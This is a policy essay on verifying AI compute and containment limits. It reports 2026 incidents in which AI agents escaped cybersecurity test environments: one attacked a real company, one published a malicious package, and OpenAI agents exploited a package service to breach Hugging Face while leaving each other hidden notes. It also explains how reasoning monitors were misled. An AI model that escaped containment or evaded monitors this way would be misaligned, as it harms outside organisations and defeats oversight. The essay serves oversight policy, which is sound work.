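A reply after two milliseconds means the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server. Network delays can make a chip seem further away than it is, but not closer. The method needs a key that nobody can extract from the chip, and enough servers near the places where chips should be. Ansari cites an estimate that it would take several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years, and rates the software version as near-term.

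The check would detect a chip that had moved to another continent, but not 20 undeclared machines in the same hall as the 100 declared ones, because all of them are in the right place. A chip that never replies can't be located, and the authority will notice the missing reply only if an inventory lists the chip.

In the United States, the Chip Security Act would require some form of location check to stop the smuggling of advanced chips to China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options in the draft as inspections, location signals from the chips, and company attestations, which here means a company's own statements rather than signed reports from hardware. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman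 co-sponsoring the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement the requirements. NVIDIA has not confirmed this publicly. Congress was still considering the bill in mid-November 2026.

Even if the bill passes, it will not solve the problem of the 20 machines for a domestic regulator. The committee's version, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), applies to chips that companies export or transfer within a foreign country, so it would not cover an American company's undeclared machines in Virginia.

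### Visiting the data centre

An inspector who visits the site can choose machines from the floor instead of from the company's list. If the hall contains all 120 machines and the inspector checks the identities of 10 at random, the chance that at least one is undeclared is

$$1 - \frac{100}{120} \times \frac{99}{119} \times \cdots \times \frac{91}{111} \approx 85\%.$$

Checking all 120 machines would make detection certain. But if the company keeps the 20 machines in another city, the chance of detection is zero however many the inspector checks. Baker and colleagues therefore treat hidden data centres and hidden work in known data centres as separate problems.

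Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors need the right to enter, a reliable inventory to compare with what they find, and little or no advance notice. The Chip Security Act's text allows "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that this does not require random timing, so companies could move chips before the inspectors arrive. The objection is sound, and the 20 machines would fit into one or two lorries.

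Power meters could monitor the site between visits, but an operator could easily hide extra machines from them at this scale. If each machine draws 10 kilowatts at full load, 100 machines at full load draw one megawatt, and so do 120 machines averaging five-sixths of full power. The authority would notice the extra machines only if it had good independent evidence of how heavily the declared ones were being used. Baker and colleagues propose combining power sensors with devices that intercept the data passing between chips, but many of these technologies do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested.

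The proposals also include protected channels for whistleblowers and interviews with staff, neither of which needs new technology. These could reveal a hidden data centre as well as hidden machines in a known one. Buying and installing 20 machines normally involves technicians, purchasing staff and whoever pays the electricity bill. These methods are weakest when the company can keep that group small and loyal, which is easier with 20 machines than with 20,000.

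## The 2026 test-environment incidents: isolation that was declared but not in force

A limit can also fail on machines that the operator has declared and believes to be secure. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each confirmed that their models had entered other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The companies switch off some safeguards to measure what the model can do, so they rely mainly on the environment's isolation to contain it.

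Anthropic had told its models, in the instructions for each test, that the environment was isolated. The companies had not declared this to a regulator, but a regulator who asked would presumably have heard the same thing.

### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its own test runs, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found three incidents on 24 July, notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published the report on 30 July. The earliest incident dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed anything either.

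All three incidents happened in environments built by Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers. The instructions told Claude, Anthropic's model, that it was in a simulation without internet access. The environments did have access, because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding with Irregular, and neither company knew. In one incident, Claude attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it before the repository removed it about an hour later.

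The first search missed a set of transcripts. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described a fourth incident, from January. The company found it only in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, a non-profit evaluator that is to investigate all four incidents. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

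Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September it had concluded that the models had also discounted evidence that they were on the real internet and acted recklessly. It still believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

Such incidents occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run, according to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs, and a random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had only a 6% chance of including any of them. But the connection was presumably open whenever the affected environments ran, whether or not the model used it. Checking the environment is therefore a much easier way to find the fault than looking for harm in the transcripts.

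In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It has since added software that monitors runs as they happen, blocks escape attempts and alerts a person. It also asks outside testers to keep environments off the internet by default and to verify this before every evaluation. Models should now be told not to use the internet, rather than that they have no access to it. Anthropic also reviewed its recent internal tests and found further misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

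### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had entered part of the company's production infrastructure and gained access to some internal datasets and credentials. The company's monitoring had detected the intrusion, and its investigators reconstructed the events from a log of more than 17,000 actions. They did not yet know whose model was responsible.

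The models had been taking a test called ExploitGym in an OpenAI environment that gave them no direct access to the internet (OpenAI, 2026). They could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and that service could reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tested and validated the environment, but the models got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the package service.

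The technical report from OpenAI shows that this was not the first escape:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training have reached the internet through the package service. Around this time an internal team sees some of the activity. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
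| 5 July | A second alert follows an outage. OpenAI takes the service offline and starts to deploy fixes. |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again, through a different flaw. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. |
| 19 July | A third alert starts the investigation that connects OpenAI's models to the intrusion the next day. |

The repaired isolation lasted about a day, and the new breach went unnoticed for 11 days. The response to the June alert is more troubling, because the monitoring worked and people decided to continue.

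OpenAI has since removed the package service from the environment. It is adding a second, independent layer of network controls and building tools that use its own models to test the isolation regularly. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

This account has better outside support than Anthropic's. Hugging Face detected the intrusion independently, and the two companies connected their investigations through stolen credentials that both had found. Much of Anthropic's account still depends on the company's search of its own records, although Irregular confirms that internet access was open.

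### Absent limits and overcome limits

These incidents involve two kinds of failure. Some limits were absent, meaning they were never in force even if someone had declared them in good faith, while others were overcome, meaning they were in force until the agent got past them through a flaw that nobody responsible knew about. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) similarly warns against treating the four cases as repeats of the same escape.

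A limit was missing in all four of Anthropic's incidents and in Meta's, which Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes to a configuration error. Meta confirmed the hack on 5 August and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. The same problem at Irregular also affected OpenAI's models, and Irregular told OpenAI about it on 29 July.

Google's case probably belongs in this group. Willison (2026) relays a report that Gemini hacked three companies in May during a test that Irregular ran. Google confirmed this in September, though it may have known earlier. Irregular attributes most of the problems it found to its controls on internet access, but this is not a finding about Gemini specifically.

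The break-in at Hugging Face happened because agents overcame a limit on their internet access, but another limit in the same incident was missing altogether. OpenAI meant most of its agents to work separately, yet they began leaving notes for each other in the package service. At first they didn't need to exploit a flaw to do this, because they all had the same login and permission to write files. Nobody had recognised that this shared access let the agents exchange messages.

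One further case fits neither kind. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave agents live internet access in an evaluation that began on 25 July. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents were authorised to attack only a simulated network, but some used real outside accounts and services. The institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour. The boundary existed only in the instructions, so no technical limit had failed. The instructions did not explain how the agents could use the internet.

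### What each check would have shown

Anthropic says carefully validating every internet path beforehand would have helped reveal its problem sooner. The rest of this comparison is inference from the published facts, not a finding by any of the companies.

| Method | Absent limit (the Irregular tests) | Overcome limit (OpenAI's test) |
|---|---|---|
| Security plan | Perhaps, while the companies were writing it | Not the flaw, but possibly the weak design |
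| Configuration audit | Yes, before the first run | Not the flaw, but the indirect path, by May |
| Check every three days | By luck, during a run | Perhaps around 29 June, from its side effects |
| Live test of outbound traffic | Yes, before the first run | No, unless the tester found the flaw |
| Attestation | Only if the measured software included the block | No |

A security plan for the Irregular tests could easily have repeated the mistake, since Anthropic would have written in good faith that the environment had no internet access. Requiring a network diagram signed by both companies might have helped, because Irregular's engineers would have had to draw the internet connection or notice that it was missing from Anthropic's diagram.

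An auditor who read the live settings, or ran a network proof on them, should have found the open route at once, but would have needed access to Irregular's systems. Even a flawless audit of Anthropic's own cloud accounts could have missed the fault, so an authority's right to inspect has to extend to contractors.

The simplest check would have been to attempt an internet connection, but the result can depend on which machine is tested. In the incident with the namesake company, Claude's starting environment had direct internet access, so one attempt would have revealed the problem. Mythos 5 appears to have reached the internet through something it found during the exercise. A test from its starting point alone might therefore have failed to connect, and the inspector would have wrongly passed the environment. The test has to cover every machine in the exercise, including those the agent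 is supposed to break into.

Attestation would have revealed the missing limit at start-up if the approved software contained a block on outside traffic and the environment had loaded without it. But if someone had recorded the reference value from the misconfigured version, every faulty run would have matched it and passed.

OpenAI's case is harder for all five methods. On 9 July an agent tried to reach the internet directly and OpenAI's network controls blocked it, so an inspector trying the same thing that day would have reported that the block worked. Attestation would have confirmed that the approved package service had loaded, but the approved service itself contained unknown flaws.

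A configuration audit could have shown that the agent could reach the package service and that the service could reach the internet, even if the auditor knew of no flaw in either. Whether this counts as a breach depends on the wording of the declaration. "No direct internet access" was true, but "no connection to any machine that can reach the internet" would have been false from the start. An authority that insisted on the second wording could have objected before the first run.

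A check every three days might also have caught some side effects. From 26 June the agents had administrator rights over the package service, and they created a user account there. A drift check that covered the service's accounts could have found this one around 29 June, six days before OpenAI's responders did but still a month after agents first reached the internet. The second escape happened on 8 July, and a check three days later would have fallen on the day the break-in at Hugging Face began.

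The tester could instead ask a capable model to try to escape, as Anthropic now recommends. The model should stop and report if it succeeds, and people should supervise it closely, ideally with the whole environment inside a second one. This is the only kind of live test with a realistic chance of finding an unknown flaw, but a failed attempt is weak evidence that no flaw exists. One of OpenAI's agents tried and failed to get out through the package service on 8 May, but agents had succeeded by 26 May, so a trial of a day or even a week might have found nothing.

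### Environments that disappear between checks

Each of Anthropic's harmful runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Suppose an authority's software checks every environment at noon on Monday and Thursday. An engineer builds a test environment at 3 p.m. on Monday, the agent works for 34 hours, and the engineer deletes the environment at 1 a.m. on Wednesday. Both checks pass because the environment did not exist at either time.

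By the formula for periodic checks, a check every three days has a 14% chance of falling within a ten-hour run and a 47% chance of falling within a 34-hour run. It is more likely to fall within a whole set of tests, which Irregular typically completes in 48 to 72 hours. The odds would also improve if the software checked the files engineers use to build the environments, because those files remain between runs.

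More frequent checks would be of limited help, because an agent can use an open connection almost immediately. Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions in its run, reaching the internet at about the 30th and publishing the malicious package around the 1,400th. If it worked at a steady pace, a check halfway through would have come in time to stop it from publishing the package, but long after it had reached the internet.

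### A check before every run

In August, a letter to Meta from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards and containment requirements. A check before every run would be an obvious requirement. Anthropic now asks its partners for such a check, and Irregular wants to revalidate evaluations before each run, partly because somebody may have registered a fictional company's name as a real website since the previous run.

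A workable procedure might be:

1. Build the environment from approved files and compare its live settings with them.
2. From every machine, try to reach a forbidden server, and confirm that the permitted connections work.
3. Confirm that shared services contain nothing left by earlier agents.
4. Check that no fictional target has the name or address of a real one.
5. Start the agent only if every check passes, and repeat the checks if anybody changes the environment first.

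The third step comes from OpenAI's experience. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to regain administrator rights. Even a new environment can therefore give its agent access to the results of a previous break-in.

Anthropic adds a check on the task itself, because an agent with an impossible task is more likely to look for a way out of its environment. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task may still be possible, but a tester should at least know that a solution exists.

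Software has to do most of the checking. If a person spent ten minutes on each of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, the work would take about 23,500 hours, or roughly 12 years for one full-time employee. An automated check of one minute per run would take 98 days of machine time, which a company could spread over many machines. The software should also block any run from starting without a passing result, because an engineer close to a deadline will be tempted to ignore a warning.

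For each run, the authority would need a numbered record with the time, the fingerprint of the configuration and the test results. It could compare these records with the cloud provider's log of machine starts to find runs that nobody had checked. When a contractor builds the environment, the AI company should repeat the connection test instead of accepting the contractor's word.

A check before the run would have stopped most of the Irregular incidents, but an agent can still overcome a working limit during the run. The authority should therefore also require monitoring that can stop a run, preferably based on network traffic. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning are useful, and OpenAI says its current ones would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But when Anthropic tried a new set of such monitors on its own incidents, they missed the one involving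 Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A program that counts connections to outside addresses can't be misled by the model's reasoning, but it must run where the agent cannot alter it and must also cover the shared services.

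## Legal access: Illinois audits and evaluators inside AI companies

A record of every test run helps an authority only if the company must hand it over and the authority can trace it to the system that produced it. The authority also needs the power to act when a check fails. If it finds an open route, for example, it must be able to order the company to stop the agent.

Most laws on advanced AI require companies to publish or send documents. Illinois goes further and requires an outsider to check on the companies every year.

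### Illinois's annual audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Legislators took many of its core duties from earlier laws in California and New York (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). Unlike the Illinois Act, neither of those laws requires annual independent audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to undergo audits and to have a safety framework begin on 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

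The audits apply to "large frontier developers", which Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes as companies that train a frontier model and had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The company with the four limits could easily fall outside that definition. Its limits bind it as the company running the agent, but somebody else may have trained the model. It may also earn far less than $500 million, since it needs only 64 GPUs.

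A covered developer must publish a framework and update it every year. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the framework must address catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations and risks from the company's own use of its models. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says auditors then assess the developer's compliance.

On that description, whether an auditor tests the deployment environment depends largely on what the company has promised. If the framework states that agents under test cannot reach the internet, the auditor has to check whether this is true, most obviously by trying to connect. If it states only that the company applies "appropriate network controls", an auditor could be satisfied after reading a policy. As with a SOC 2 report, a company that promises less can fail on fewer points. Illinois could reduce this problem by requiring each framework to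 list the company's declared limits in a testable form.

The developer must retain an independent third party for the audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The company therefore hires its own auditor, as companies do under FedRAMP. The Act also sets rules on access and on how the results are reported, kept and published. For a declared limit, the most useful thing to publish would be a list of the tests the auditor ran, with the date and machine for each, because an auditor could state that the developer complied without having tested any machine.

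Even so, Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) is right to treat the audits as a change of direction, since the earlier laws rely mainly on what developers write about themselves. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the state's attorney general oversee and enforce the Act, which sets different penalties for first and later violations.

### What other authorities can inspect

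California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow the framework. A false claim about a limit could therefore cost up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's revenue. The Act doesn't provide for inspections of infrastructure, so state officials depend on what developers send them and what whistleblowers report. A prosecutor could demand more records in an investigation, but only after something had raised suspicion.

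New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. It too relies mainly on developers' own documents.

The European Commission has stronger powers over general-purpose AI models and has been able to use them since August 2026. Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, it can demand documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. That could include firewall settings and change logs, because Article 55 requires providers of the riskiest models to protect the models' physical infrastructure too. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. They can ask for access through the provider's programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover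 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

An Article 92 evaluation examines the model, so an expert who sends it prompts learns how it behaves but very little about which network addresses the machines running it can reach. The article's phrase "further appropriate technical means" might cover a connection test from inside the environment, but the article does not mention entering a data centre. EU product law lets national authorities inspect premises without notice, but that power applies to products on the market, such as high-risk AI systems, and not to general-purpose models as such.

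### METR's staff at Anthropic

AI companies have meanwhile begun to voluntarily give outsiders access. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised "ongoing, employee-like access" for a resident team that would verify the company's safety commitments and report incidents. He compared its members to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work.

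Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with its equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto what they publish but can require some redactions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, which get less access and narrower rights to publish.

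METR's first large report under high access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on it for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this report. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions.

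METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know where they have to take METR's word. An authority should not have to rely on that, and could insist on seeing the unredacted report.

Redaction should also do less harm to a report on declared limits. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other AI developers move faster. A finding that the agent's machines could reach only two outside addresses would hardly help a competitor. The company would have a better case for withholding the network diagram, which could help an attacker.

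### OpenAI's pilots

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched Amodei's promise of employee-level access in September. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations for a pilot: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the programme as much more restrictive than the promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, though he welcomed the choice of organisations and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to run the pilot.

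*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the non-profit research lab Transluce, describes the lab's terms of access in unusual detail. From early December, Transluce's staff have six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI runs only internally, and read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff in advance and decides on any request for more access. It pays for computing but not for Transluce's work. Transluce says this is "not comparable" to employee-level access.

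Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to redact non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. If such a model broke out of its environment during the six weeks, the public would not learn about it from Transluce's report. The complete version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes to that committee.

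Under one of the terms, Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. This term would suit an authority well, because if a company refused to show the authority a firewall rule, the public would at least know.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has a similar right. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on them. Apollo has already used its right to explain the limits of its work. On 4 December, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might prevent a definite finding.

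### Government evaluators under the draft SAFE AI Act

Companies that voluntarily give evaluators access can also withdraw it. In a letter to the Senate, the advocacy group ARI and other organisations argued that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow" and that audits must be mandatory (ARI, 2026). The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, but the companies would also choose these auditors.

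Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies and create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The sponsors also promise civil penalties and emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). States could set stricter rules, so Illinois could keep its audits.

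Publication matters less for a government evaluator than for METR or Transluce. If the evaluator can show the regulator the raw evidence, the regulator can act on it even if the public never sees it. But Congress is a long way from passing the bill, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. Even if it were signed in January 2027, few evaluators would be in place before the middle of 2028.

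### What a resident could notice

Suppose an authority could choose between an annual audit of the company with the four limits and two residents in its offices.

An annual auditor can find a one-hour lapse in a complete change log, but if lapses are spread evenly over the year, the auditor will find it six months after it happened, on average. An evaluator working inside the company can read the same log every Monday and run connection tests without warning.

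Residents are also more likely than auditors to learn facts that nobody records as evidence. The research team's second cloud account appears in no inventory, but a resident may hear an engineer complain at lunch that its GPUs are slow. A resident in a planning meeting may hear that the agent will soon be able to edit an administrator's script, and can object before anyone grants the permission. To find the same problem, an auditor who arrives the following spring would have to know which script to ask about.

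Evaluators inside a company can also observe people's decisions more easily than outsiders can. An evaluator who could read OpenAI's incident channel in June 2026 might have questioned the on-call staff's advice to let the ExploitGym run continue.

But a resident evaluator who works 40 hours a week is away for 76% of the week, and agents run at night, so residents still need automatic checks and logs. "Employee-like" access may also fall short of what the four limits require, because many technology companies let only a few engineers read the settings of live systems. An authority should explicitly ask for read-only access to the control plane. It would also need network engineers, since the OpenAI pilots that Transluce and Apollo describe are about model behaviour.

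An annual auditor also has some advantages. An auditor who checks every account in order may find a machine that an evaluator inside the company has overlooked for months, and a fixed procedure makes it possible to compare companies.

### Capture and cost

The longer resident evaluators stay at a company, the more they may come to see things as the company does. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and would fail the independence rules that apply to accountants. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

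The point about authority is hard to dispute, because a bank supervisor's right to be in the building comes from the law. The charge of capture is less certain. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A captured evaluator could easily have found an excuse to leave out the second judgment.

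Rotating residents between companies, for example every year or two, would help, as would independent funding. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators, so that companies would no longer select their own.

Resident evaluators require much more labour than auditors. Maintaining METR's staffing at Anthropic, two and a half people, for a year would take 130 person-weeks. An audit by three people over four weeks takes 12, so one resident team uses the labour of almost eleven audits. Money is less of an obstacle. If each person costs $300,000 a year, the team would cost $750,000, or 0.15% of $500 million in revenue.

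Qualified people are harder to find, and the companies they inspect can usually pay them more than an authority can. A resident who hopes to be hired by the company has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Microsoft hired the Justice Department official who had approved GCC High. OpenAI's protocols for its pilots include cooling-off periods. An authority could write one into its residents' contracts, but would then have to pay enough to recruit people who accept it.
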